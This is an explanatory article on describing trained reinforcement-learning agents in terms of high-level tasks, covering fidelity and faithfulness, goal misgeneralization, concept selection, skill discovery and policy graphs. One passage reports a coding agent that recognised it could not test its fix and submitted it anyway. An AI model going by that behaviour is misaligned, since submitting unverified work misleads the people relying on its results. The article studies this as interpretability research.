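# Explaining Learned Agent Policies in Terms of High-Level Tasks

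## What a policy is and what a high-level description of it claims

A trained agent acts in small steps. A game-playing program presses one button at a time, and a robot arm turns a joint by a few degrees. People who ask what the agent is doing usually want an answer in terms of high-level tasks, which each span many small actions, such as "fetching the key" or "clearing a path for the box". Explaining a learned policy in these terms means deriving a short, readable description from the agent's actions or from the numbers inside its neural network. The description then needs checking, because it can fit all of the agent's observed behavior and still be wrong about what causes that behavior.

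### States, actions, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each time step it receives the current state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes this as a Markov decision process, the usual form, which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the reward for an action in a state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. In many problems the agent receives only part of the state, such as a camera image, which is called an observation. Training pushes the agent towards a high return, the total reward over a run. Most formulations also give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a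 number just below 1.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. *ReShap* (2026), a paper on interpretable reinforcement learning, calls a policy deterministic if it gives a single action for each state and stochastic if it gives a probability distribution over actions. In most modern agents, the policy is a neural network that takes pixels or sensor readings as input and outputs action probabilities. Neither the reward nor the network's weights are labeled with concepts such as "key".

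One run of the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) of states and actions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states that a policy induces a probability distribution over trajectories, given the starting states and the transition function. A set of recordings is therefore a sample from that distribution. It shows what the policy did in the states it reached, but not what it would do in others.

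Other agents use a sequence model as their policy. This is a network, usually a transformer, that predicts the next action from previous observations and actions. The design comes from language models, which fit the definition of a policy fairly well. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model is the policy. The main consequence for describing a sequence-model agent is that its input is a history, so it can act differently at two moments that look identical on the screen because different things happened earlier.

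### One agent, three accounts

In an invented example, an agent moves through a ten-by-ten grid. A locked door separates it from the exit, and a key lies somewhere on the agent's side of the door. The agent sees an image of the level and has six actions: four moves, "pick up" and "open". It earns a reward only when it reaches the exit. The layout changes from level to level, but in every training level the key is the only red object. After training, the agent solves almost any new level of this kind.

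Suppose the agent solves one level in 31 actions, and a log of the run reads "right, right, up, pick up, left" and so on. The log is complete and exact, so a reader can look up which action the agent took at step 17, but it doesn't show what the first four actions have in common.

A heat map, or saliency map, shows which parts of the image mattered for one action. One common method, which Saulières describes, is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how far the policy's output shifts, and repeat this across the whole image. The key might light up at the second step of the run. An observer would know that the agent's choice depended on those pixels, but not what the agent was about to do with the key. The observer also couldn't tell whether the key's shape or its colour mattered, since both occupy the same pixels. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier survey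 with the same main title, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) regard saliency as insufficient for explaining agents because people draw highly subjective conclusions from it.

The task-level description is "it fetches the key, opens the door and walks to the exit". A reader learns from it what the 31 actions accomplish together and what to expect next. Of the three accounts, only this one covers levels nobody has recorded, which also makes it the easiest to get wrong.

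### The mapping and what it throws away

A task-level description relies on a function φ: X → Z. The set Z is the concept vocabulary, a short list of tasks or labels fixed in advance. The set X can hold states, stretches of a trajectory, or activations, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026), X is the set of states S. Each concept is a yes/no function cᵢ: S → {0, 1}, and φ maps a state to its list of answers. With k concepts there are at most 2ᵏ different lists, and fewer in practice, because many combinations cannot occur in the environment.

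We can describe the key agent's situation with three true-or-false concepts: "has the key", "door is open" and "at the exit". These allow eight lists of values, but only four can occur if the agent keeps the key after use, because the door cannot open without the key and the exit lies behind the door. The positions of the agent and key alone allow 9,900 arrangements, and the mapping deliberately discards detail by sorting them all into four groups. Milani and colleagues make the same point about summaries of an agent's long-term behaviour, which leave out detail to stay readable.

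The loss is harmless only if the differences between the merged states do not matter. Raman and colleagues state the natural condition that two states should have different concepts if their best actions differ. "Has no key" fails this test for single moves, since it covers states where the agent should go left and states where it should go right. A description at this level cannot predict button presses, though it may predict the next task perfectly well, so anyone who scores it has to specify which of the two the score measures. Raman and colleagues build agents that act through their concepts, so a bad merge reduces those agents' reward. When someone describes a finished agent from outside, a bad merge does not affect the agent but misleads the reader.

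"Has no key" is a fact about the level, whereas "is fetching the key" attributes a task to the agent. Mapping every state without a key to "fetching the key" therefore assumes that the agent is pursuing that task, which is what needed to be shown. A mapping from stretches of trajectory is somewhat better because it can account for whether the agent is approaching the key. We can also look for the task inside the agent by mapping from its activations with a probe (a small classifier that reads a concept off the network's internal numbers).

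### Three claims of rising strength

"It fetches the key, opens the door and walks to the exit" can be a claim about how the recorded runs went. It can also be a prediction that the agent will do the same in levels nobody has watched, or a claim that the policy itself identifies the key as a key and that its choices depend on this. Researchers use three measures that correspond roughly to these claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

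Fidelity is how often a description, or a simpler model that stands in for the policy, matches what the policy does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language processing whose distinctions carry over to agents, define it as an accuracy score for any explanation that can itself make decisions. For a stand-in policy π̂ and N states it is

F = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)],

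where the bracketed term is 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they do not. Computed on recorded states, F supports the claim about the past. The number depends heavily on the choice of states, as *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) points out. The obvious choice is the states that the original agent visits, but a stand-in that runs on its own will drift into others. The same paper warns that a stand-in with high fidelity may still perform badly at the task. The key agent shows how: a stand-in that copies 30 of the 31 actions and misses only "pick up" has a fidelity of 97% on that run and never gets through the door.

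Simulatability is how well a person, or a model in a person's place, can predict the agent's behaviour in new situations from the description alone. It bears on the claim about unseen levels, but is hard to measure because the predictor also uses its own prior knowledge. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations of those classifiers. On several datasets the predictors scored above 0.7 when they had only the task and the names of the classes. The test cases held equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifier outputs, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would have scored 0.5. Explanations added little, although the experiments do not establish that the predictors ignored them. The same problem arises with the key agent. Anyone who has played a video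 game will guess "key first, then door" without reading a description, so a test should measure how much the description improves predictions over having none.

A description is faithful to a policy if its concepts are the ones that determine the policy's choices. Matching those choices in the observed cases is not enough. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead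 to different conclusions.

The literature uses "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably. Milani and colleagues define fidelity as how faithful an explanation is to the model's prediction. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports that researchers use both terms for how well an explanation captures a model's behaviour. It adds that for explanations that can simulate a model, faithfulness generally means how closely they approximate its output. A paper that reports a "faithful" description of an agent may therefore have measured only whether the description agrees with the agent on recorded states.

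### Predicting well for the wrong reason

Suppose one version of the key agent heads for key-shaped objects and another heads for anything red. They behave identically in the training levels, where the key is the only red object. The description "It fetches the key" therefore has perfect fidelity to both. It also has high simulatability, because it lets a reader predict both agents in thousands of new layouts, as long as the key stays red. Yet it is faithful only to the first agent. A level with a blue key and a red ball would distinguish the two agents, but nobody would build that level without first suspecting that colour might matter.

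Matching behaviour in every situation tested does not settle how a policy works. Milani and colleagues raise this point about methods that convert a network with memory into a small state machine, where the agent acts like the machine without working that way internally. One could object that the description has only failed as a prediction, and that faithfulness is just prediction over a wide enough range of situations. New situations do often reveal that a description is unfaithful, but no one can test every situation.

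Something close to the red-key problem has happened in real agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The description "it goes to the line" fit the agent's behaviour in training but was wrong about the policy it had learned. The obvious correction seems to be "it goes by colour".

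In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found that this repair was only partly right. Among 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels, many preferred a green line to a yellow gem, as if they went by shape, while others chose the gem. The researchers propose that the image format explains this. The agent receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow goal through either the red grid or the green one, and training does not favour either. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot see a green line on a black background.

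To check this, they compared two choices for each agent: a green line against a red line, which differ only in colour, and a yellow gem against a red line. Agents' preferences in the first choice explained a good part of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a relationship they call reasonably strong but less robust than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, a pattern that the colour grids alone do not explain. So "goes by shape" could describe an agent's choices accurately but misidentify their cause, and the better account also has exceptions. The result also limits any such description to one trained network, because repeating the training with another seed may produce an agent for which the description is false.

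A description can also be wrong about an agent's purpose. In another of Langosco and colleagues' environments, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only the chests bring reward. They trained it with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests, where it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. "It fetches keys in order to open chests" fits the training levels, but the "in order to" part fails in the test levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and its substitute lead to clearly different behaviour. In its version of this environment, most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing, and most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are not. None of the invented key agent's training levels distinguishes "key" from "red object", so more recordings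 from such levels would not help show which one it seeks.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation loses information by definition, so it will always depart from the model on some inputs, and that the useful question is how faithful it is and for which inputs. For example, a description of the key agent could be right about the door but wrong about the key.

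### Where this work sits, and its order

Saulières surveys more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain. He counts 176 works on an agent's policy as a whole, 90 on single actions and 13 on particular sequences of behaviour. Heat maps fall in the single-action group. Task-level descriptions fall mostly in the policy-level group, though a description of one run in terms of tasks would count as a sequence explanation. The policy-level group includes 20 works on hierarchical policies, which are built to split a job into sub-tasks, nine that replace an opaque policy with a graph, and only three that visualise a network's internal representation of states. The survey only includes papers up to 2024, so it misses later work on activations.

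Describing a policy in high-level terms takes four steps. The first is choosing the concepts, which limits every later step. For example, nobody can write "it goes to the red thing" if the vocabulary has no word for colour. The second step is mapping recorded behaviour or activations onto those concepts. The third is presenting the result, perhaps in a few sentences or as a policy graph, whose nodes are groups of states and whose edges carry probabilities. The fourth is testing the description by changing the level or the activations and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. For the key agent, a good first test would be a level with a blue key and a red ball.

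## Choosing the concepts for the description

Researchers get concepts for the description in four main ways. An expert can write them, an algorithm can find recurring stretches of behaviour in recordings, a search can produce logical formulas that characterise groups of runs, or researchers can collect the words they and their colleagues already use for agents.

### Concepts written by an expert

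The most direct way to choose the concepts is to ask someone who knows the task. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, built a small game in which an agent tries to reach a goal and collect three fuel pods while an adversary chases it. They chose a few "milestones", events that matter in the game: reaching a pod, reaching the goal and getting caught. They then labelled each time step with the milestone that came next. For pods, the label also recorded which one, such as the pod closest to the agent or furthest from the adversary. This produced seven labels, which they called strategies.

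Readers understand such labels at once, and a program can check a milestone directly from the state. Predicates like these can also define the nodes of a policy graph. But using these labels means assuming that the agent was heading for whatever it reached next. Acharya and colleagues say they use "strategy" loosely, since a milestone may play no part in the reward. One of their seven labels, "agent caught", is something that happens to the agent, although they left out failed runs when they modelled strategies.

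They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions, to predict the label from 132 features of the current state, such as whether the adversary was nearer to the goal than the agent was. The tree chose the right label 78% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, was only 44%, so it did badly on some of the rarer labels. Perhaps the features didn't determine which pod the agent would go for, or the tree was too small to capture the pattern.

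### Skills discovered in recordings

An expert can only list tasks that they think of, so skill discovery looks for repeated behaviour in the recordings instead. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiSD, a method meant mainly to help train new agents, but its output is also a vocabulary of tasks. HiSD needs only observations, not actions or rewards. The researchers tested it on runs of a planning program playing Craftax, a two-dimensional game of gathering and crafting, and of a trained network playing Minecraft from raw pixels.

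HiSD first turns each frame into a list of numbers that summarises the image. The researchers set K, the maximum number of skills, and the method learns a typical frame, or prototype, for each. It then calculates a cost matrix C, whose entries measure how much each frame differs from each prototype, and looks for an assignment Γ of frames to skills that minimises

⟨C, Γ⟩ + α · R(Γ) + λ · D(Γ).

The first term is the total mismatch between frames and their assigned prototypes. R penalizes giving different skills to frames close together in time, which stops the labels from flickering. D is a softer penalty for skill proportions that are far from a target, usually equal use. The weights α and λ set the strength of the two penalties. Each frame then takes its best-supported skill.

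The method next shortens every unbroken stretch of one skill to a single symbol, so a run of several hundred frames might become "1 2 3 4". The Sequitur algorithm then looks for repeated patterns in these sequences. Suppose two runs are "1 2 3 4" and "1 2 3 5". The pair "1 2" occurs twice, so Sequitur replaces it with a new symbol A, which gives "A 3 4" and "A 3 5". Now "A 3" occurs twice and becomes B. Since A appears only inside B, the algorithm removes it, leaving B = "1 2 3" and the runs "B 4" and "B 5". If skills 1 to 3 are collecting wood, building a workbench and making a wooden pickaxe, B is the larger task of getting a pickaxe. A marker between runs prevents patterns from spanning two runs.

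On the simplest Craftax task, two older methods did better than HiSD, though they also had action labels and the correct order of subtasks. HiSD did better on the harder Craftax tasks and in Minecraft.

### Who names a discovered skill

HiSD groups frames and gives each group a number, but people have to supply names such as "wood". Harvey and colleagues wrote a program that labels frames using changes in the player's inventory and a log of interactions, then matched HiSD's numbers to those labels. They describe the labels as annotations based on domain knowledge, not universal truths. The names for HiSD's groups therefore still came from an expert's list.

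A skill number may also mean different things in different runs. The researchers scored each match between a number and a label by dividing the frames they share by the frames that either covers. In Minecraft with 44 labels, the average score was 49% when they matched numbers to labels separately for each run, but 12% when each number had to keep one label across all runs. Rare labels may explain part of the drop, because they count as much as common ones in the average. Still, someone who watches one recording and names skill 7 "mining oak" could easily be wrong about skill 7 in the next recording.

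Names that imply a goal are even riskier. In Minecraft's first-person view, walking towards wood looks the same as walking towards stone. HiSD uses the surrounding frames to label these stretches of walking, so the label depends partly on what the agent did afterwards. If an agent set out for stone but came across a tree and stopped to chop it, HiSD could label the walk "walking to wood".

Some methods also alter the data in ways that would mislead a reader. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) splits demonstrations of robot tasks into segments and groups similar segments into numbered skills. It then finds the most typical skill sequence for each task and forces every run of that task to fit it. This makes sense for building a controller, but it would hide the unusual runs, which matter most for an explanation.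 If the key agent went to a red ball in one run out of twenty, the aligned data could still show "key, door, exit" in all twenty.

### Formulas for groups of runs

Temporal logic makes it possible to describe behaviour without inventing a name for each group. Its formulas are precise statements about the order of events. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) applied it to two agents, one trained and one hand-programmed, that try to capture an enemy command centre in the war game StarCraft II. At each time step they recorded true-or-false features of the conditions in the game (such as the size of each force) and of the agent's actions.

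They first sorted the runs into clusters, which required turning each run into a fixed-length list of numbers. For a condition feature fᵢ, the number is Σₜ γᵗ fᵢᵗ, which counts how often the feature is true and gives more weight to early steps. To preserve the order of actions, they took each pair of action values u and v, found every case where u comes before v, and averaged e^(−κ·gap), where the gap is the number of steps between them and κ sets how quickly the weight fades. The result is high if v usually follows soon after u. They then used a standard algorithm to merge similar runs step by step, and chose the number of clusters that made the clusters most compact and most distinct from one another.

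The second stage searches for formulas that describe each cluster. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "implies", the language has four operators that deal with time:

- X(φ): φ is true at the next step.
- F(φ): φ is true at some point from now on.
- G(φ): φ is true at every step from now on.
- U(φ, ψ): φ stays true until ψ becomes true.

F(at the exit) means that the key agent eventually reaches the exit. A program can check a formula like this against any new run, and a person can translate it into a short sentence.

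A formula can be true but uninformative about the policy. G(door is open ⇒ has the key) holds for every possible agent in the key-and-door game, because the door can't open without the key. Sequeira and colleagues look for formulas that distinguish the agent's behaviour from a random agent's, which helps filter out such cases. However, these formulas may not distinguish the clusters from one another, so two clusters may not yield distinct strategies. The formulas also contain only features the researchers chose to record, so the method still relies on an expert's vocabulary.

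### A taxonomy built from researchers' descriptions

Agents built on language models write text and use software tools in many domains, so no single list of game events could cover them. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a vocabulary from the sentences researchers use to describe such agents. Their taxonomy, Act-ONOMY, has 10 actions, 46 subactions and 120 leaf categories. The actions are grounding (exchanging information with users, tools or surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory. Executing, for example, has the subaction "terminating", which includes the leaf category "terminate rollout with submission".

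The team started with 35 papers from 2024 to 2026, from which a language model extracted 780 sentences about agent behaviour. They set aside seven papers for testing and dropped eight as off-topic, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers. The first 53 leaf categories came from an existing theory of language agents. For each sentence, the model then suggested an existing category or a new one, and the six co-authors reviewed the suggestions. The list grew to 146 leaf categories before they merged it down to 120, supported by 158 descriptions. They included a few subactions for theoretical reasons, although the papers contain no examples of them. When the team applied the finished list to the seven test papers, they found no new actions and only minor variations on the subactions. They expected the number of leaf categories to keep growing.

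To see whether people apply the categories in the same way, the researchers used Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two co-authors who labelled sentences from papers at first reached only 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for subactions. They spent about an hour and a half clarifying the definitions, then reached 0.87 and 0.72 on 20 new sentences.

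Labelling quotes from actual runs was harder, especially at the finer levels. The table gives kappa between two people, between a person and each of three language models, and among the three models (using a version of kappa for several coders). The three columns come from different samples.

| Level | Two people (90 quotes) | Person and model (36 quotes) | Three models (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
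| Action | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76 |
| Subaction | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71 |
| Leaf | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65 |

At the leaf level, the two people chose the same category for only 30% of the quotes. The models' labels matched each other far more often than they matched a person's, so agreement between models is poor evidence that a label is right.

Gao and colleagues then used a language model to profile three agents from 100 runs of each. AG2 solved maths word problems, while HyperAgent and SWE-agent tried to fix reported problems in software. Executing made up 29.5% of SWE-agent's labels, 20.3% of AG2's and 17.3% of HyperAgent's. HyperAgent's most common action was reasoning, at 24.0%, compared with 15.7% for SWE-agent. AG2 had the highest share of evaluating, at 13.6%, possibly because its runs include instructions to verify answers. It hardly ever reflected (0.8%, compared with 4.7% for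 HyperAgent and 3.7% for SWE-agent).

These profiles are fairly stable. On a scale where 0 means identical, profiles from separate samples of one agent's runs typically differed by 0.06 to 0.07, while profiles of different agents differed by 0.15 to 0.24. The agents worked on different problems, so it's less clear why their profiles differ. None of the problems in HyperAgent's sample is on its list of solved problems, so its profile may not describe its successful runs.

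The leaf categories revealed one pattern that the broad profiles could not. In a failed run, SWE-agent wrote that it should test its fix, recognised that it couldn't run the server it needed, and submitted the fix anyway. The team then checked 32 runs and found that the agent recognised a limit and submitted anyway in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. These are too few cases to establish a link with failure, and identifying the pattern depends on the categories that people apply least consistently.

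Gao and colleagues conclude that their checks support comparing agents at the action level in the settings they sampled, but that fine-grained interpretation and diagnosis need more validation. They also note that papers may describe what researchers designed an agent to do and leave out behaviour that appears only when the agent runs.

### When a vocabulary is sufficient for decisions

People may agree on how to apply a vocabulary even if it leaves out something the agent responds to. We can check for this using Raman and colleagues' condition. If two states share all their concept values but call for different actions, the vocabulary is missing something.

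Their performance guarantee uses a stricter condition that also takes account of how much each action is worth. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The distance between two states is

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

The abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states that share all their concept values. For the best policy that uses only these concepts, the expected return from any state falls short of the optimum by at most

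2ε / (1 − γ)².

If ε is zero, nothing is lost. Otherwise the guarantee can be very weak. With γ = 0.99, the limit on the loss is 20,000 times ε, so an error of 0.001 gives a limit of 20, which is meaningless in a game with a maximum reward of 1. The researchers note that this factor is standard in the theory and difficult to improve.

Their selection method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), chooses at most k concepts from a list of candidates. It minimises the sum of D over the pairs of states that the chosen concepts fail to separate. The chosen concepts must also separate at least a share ρ of the pairs with different best actions. The researchers prove that the method finds the smallest ε possible with k concepts from the list if ρ is 0 and the method separates pairs strictly in order of distance. The proof doesn't cover the version they tested, in which they set ρ to 0.75 and dropped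 the ordering rule because this worked better.

The researchers tested DRS in pole balancing, a MiniGrid game with a key and a door, the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and simulated insulin dosing. In each case they selected a quarter of the candidate concepts, trained an agent to act through them (a design known as a concept bottleneck) and measured its reward. They compared DRS with random selection and two simpler selection rules. When the agent had perfectly accurate concept values, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in pole balancing, 44% in insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. These rewards measure how well a new agent can act on the chosen concepts. To describe an existing agent, we would need to apply the same test to that agent's own actions.

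In MiniGrid, DRS typically chose 11 of 44 candidates. Three were about the direction the agent was facing, three about its position, two about nearby obstacles, and one each about the key's position, the door's position and whether the door was open. The two simpler rules did not pick the direction concepts. Few people would mention "facing left" if asked what the agent was doing, but the agent's next move depends on it. For a description in terms of high-level tasks, a better requirement is that states with the same concept values lead to the same next task.

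### How a vocabulary can hide the feature an agent follows

One version of the key agent goes to anything red. We could describe its behavior using the layout of the level, the positions of the agent, key and door, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. This vocabulary passes the test in the training levels. The only red object there is always the key, so states that share all these values lead to the same action.

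A description that uses only the key's position fails in a level with a blue key and a red ball. Two states can have the key in the same place but the ball in different places, and the agent will move differently in each.

Adding a concept such as "there is a red object other than the key" wouldn't help if all the recordings came from the training levels. It would be false in every state, so it couldn't separate any two states and DRS would gain nothing by choosing it. Sequeira and colleagues' StarCraft method would also discard it, because the method removes any number that is the same for every run before forming clusters. Skill discovery wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the key-seeking and red-seeking agents produce identical recordings.

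Anyone choosing a vocabulary should vary features such as colour before recording the runs, even if they seem irrelevant. This still won't catch features that nobody has a word for, and chess-playing networks may well use such features.

### How fine the concepts should be

Concepts that are too coarse hide differences that matter. In their pole-balancing experiments, Raman and colleagues found that an agent with only two concepts could reach no more than 38 on a scale of 0 to 100. With three concepts and 95% accurate readings, it reached 77. A merged category can also be misleading. Harvey and colleagues combined many of their 44 Minecraft labels to make a set of 14, and their "mined log" category includes using a log as well as mining one, so a reader can't tell which the agent did.

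If the concepts are too fine, the description becomes hard to read and mistakes build up. With the 44 labels, HiSD's task trees had an average of 283 nodes, which is far too many to explain how an agent collects two blocks of stone. With 14 labels, the average fell to 84. Trees built from the researchers' own labels had only 21 to 23 nodes, so most of this size came from errors in finding the skills. Sequitur treats two sequences as different even if they differ by a single mistaken label, so each of the 500 runs got its own tree in both settings. The trees therefore gave no shared account of what the agent usually does.

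The right level of detail depends on what the reader wants to know. The concepts "key", "door" and "exit" are enough to explain how the key agent finishes an ordinary level, but to explain why it walks past a blue key, we need concepts that distinguish going to the key from going to something red. A hierarchy can support both explanations, with broad tasks at the top and details underneath, as long as people can apply the detailed labels consistently, which they mostly could not do in Act-ONOMY.

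## Turning recorded behaviour into a graph of tasks

After choosing a vocabulary, people can condense many recordings into a single policy graph. Each node is an abstract state, a group of states with the same description in that vocabulary. Each edge gives the probability that the agent takes a certain action in one group and ends up in another. The basic method needs only recordings, so it also works for agents whose network and reward are secret.

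### Counting actions and transitions

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the agent many times and record the states and actions. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, advise keeping as much of the original state as possible, because later questions may call for a different mapping.
2. Use the mapping φ to replace each state s with its abstract state z = φ(s).
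3. Count N(z), the number of recorded steps that start in z, and N(z, a, z′), the number of those steps in which the agent takes action a and moves to z′.
4. Divide the counts to estimate each probability: P̂(z′, a | z) = N(z, a, z′) / N(z).
5. Prune edges that are too rare to estimate or that would clutter the graph.
6. Label each node in words.
7. Query the graph, for example by asking what the agent does once it has the key.

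The estimate in step 4 combines the agent's choice with the environment's response:

P(z′, a | z) = P(a | z) · P(z′ | z, a).

An edge can have a low probability because the agent rarely tries the action or because the action rarely works. Only P(a | z), the probability that the agent takes action a in state z, describes the policy. Saulières lists readable substitutes for a policy separately from readable versions of the decision process, but a policy graph is partly both.

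### A thousand runs of the key agent

Suppose someone records 1,000 runs of the key agent and sorts the states by the concepts "has the key", "door is open" and "at the exit". The agent gets the key in 900 runs. It opens the door in 720 of those 900 runs, and reaches the exit in 684 of those 720.

| From | To | Runs that continue | Runs that stop here | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
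| No key | Has the key | 900 of 1,000 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Has the key | Door is open | 720 of 900 | 180 | 0.80 |
| Door is open | At the exit | 684 of 720 | 36 | 0.95 |

The agent fails in 316 runs, and in 180 of them it has the key but never opens the door. The graph shows where the runs fail but not why. If the recordings show that the agent stood at the door and chose "open" in most of those 180 runs, the lock is probably at fault. If they show that it never went near the door, the problem is probably in the policy.

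These probabilities are per run, whereas the formula above counts steps. Suppose the 1,000 runs spend 12,000 steps in "no key". After 11,000 of those steps the agent still has no key, after 900 it has one, and after 100 the run ends. The edge to "has the key" then has a probability of 900/12,000, or 7.5%. This is the agent's average chance of getting the key on a single step. If we ignore the steps that stay in the same node, we get 900/1,000 again, which is the chance of getting the key at some point in the run.

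The reliability of each estimate also depends on how often the agent visits the node. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a probability p estimated from n visits is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 80% edge, this is about 1.3 percentage points with 900 visits, but would be about 13 with ten. Adding concepts splits the recordings among more nodes, leaving fewer visits for each. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how much the nodes can express and how reliable their probabilities are, and add that the states people most want explained are often rare.

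### The Markov assumption

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684, which is exactly the share of runs that reached the exit. The two must match because this graph has only one route, so the counts cancel. When several routes lead to the same node, multiplying along a route relies on the Markov assumption that what happens next depends only on the current abstract state, not on how the agent got there.

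The assumption fails if the agent remembers something that the abstract state omits. Suppose the key agent is a sequence model, and in 450 of the 900 runs it passes the door on its way to the key. In those runs it remembers where the door is and opens it 432 times (96%). In the other 450 it has to search for the door and opens it 288 times (64%). The total is still 720, so the edge's probability is still 80%. Suppose we then split "no key" into two nodes according to whether the agent has passed the door, but keep a single node for "has the key". The graph gives an 80% chance of opening the door on either route, which is 16 points too low when the agent has passed the door and 16 points too high when it hasn't.

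Splitting "has the key" in the same way would fix this case. We can look for such cases by checking whether a node's outgoing probabilities depend on the previous node, though an agent may remember things from much further back. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (2013) uses "policy graph" in an older sense, in which nodes are labelled with actions and edges with observations. It notes that a policy that acts differently after every possible history needs an infinite tree.

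An agent with no memory can fail the same check. If "has the key" covers states both near the door and far from it, the previous node may indicate the distance, which affects what happens next. A failed check therefore shows that the abstract state omits something relevant, but not that the agent remembers it.

### Nodes from hand-written predicates

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) introduced the approach that later work followed. People write true-or-false predicates about the state, and states with the same predicate values share a node in the graph. According to Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, the graph can be used to answer three kinds of question: when the agent takes a given action, why it acted as it did in a given state, and what it will do under given conditions.

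The answers come from the stored probabilities. To find what the key agent does under some condition, a program averages P(a | z) over the nodes that meet the condition, giving more weight to nodes the agent visits often. To find when the agent chooses "open", the program lists the nodes where "open" is the most likely action. These answers cover only the next action, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues added desires and intentions to the graph.

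Simple predicates were good enough in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. Another option is to use a decision tree to choose the predicates based on differences in the agent's actions, but this can produce labels such as "sugar high" whose threshold means nothing to a reader. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends policy summaries to teams, covering how the agents cooperate and the order of their tasks.

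### Abstract Policy Graphs

States with the same predicates don't always lead to the same behaviour. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tried to build nodes from states that the agent treats alike. Comparing all future actions from every state would take too much computation, so they compared the states' values instead. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the agent's policy. States with similar values probably lead to similar futures.

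Their algorithm first makes one set of states for each action. Within each set, it then calculates the importance of every yes/no feature f:

I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁).

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states where f is false and true, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states in the set. Suppose the average value is 0.5 with the door closed and 0.9 with it open. If half the states have an open door, the size of I is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If only a tenth do, it is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The algorithm splits on the feature with the largest absolute importance and repeats this until every importance is below a threshold. An exact list of feature values then defines each node, so a reader can see which changes would move a state to another node.

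Because the algorithm checks one feature at a time, it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the value is high when exactly one of two features is true, and all four combinations are equally common. The average value is then the same whether a given feature is true or false, so both features get an importance of zero and the algorithm doesn't split the set. The algorithm can also fail to separate different tasks when their states have similar values. For example, the key agent might step left towards the key in one state and left towards the exit in another, with the same expected return.

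Topin and Veloso tested the method in PrereqWorld, an invented manufacturing problem in which making one item uses up others. With 15 items there are 32,768 states. With transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, the graphs were correct about whether a feature mattered over 93% of the time, and this rose to 98.7% with transitions from 80% of those states. As the number of states rose from 32 to about a billion, the number of nodes in the graphs grew more slowly than the number of items.

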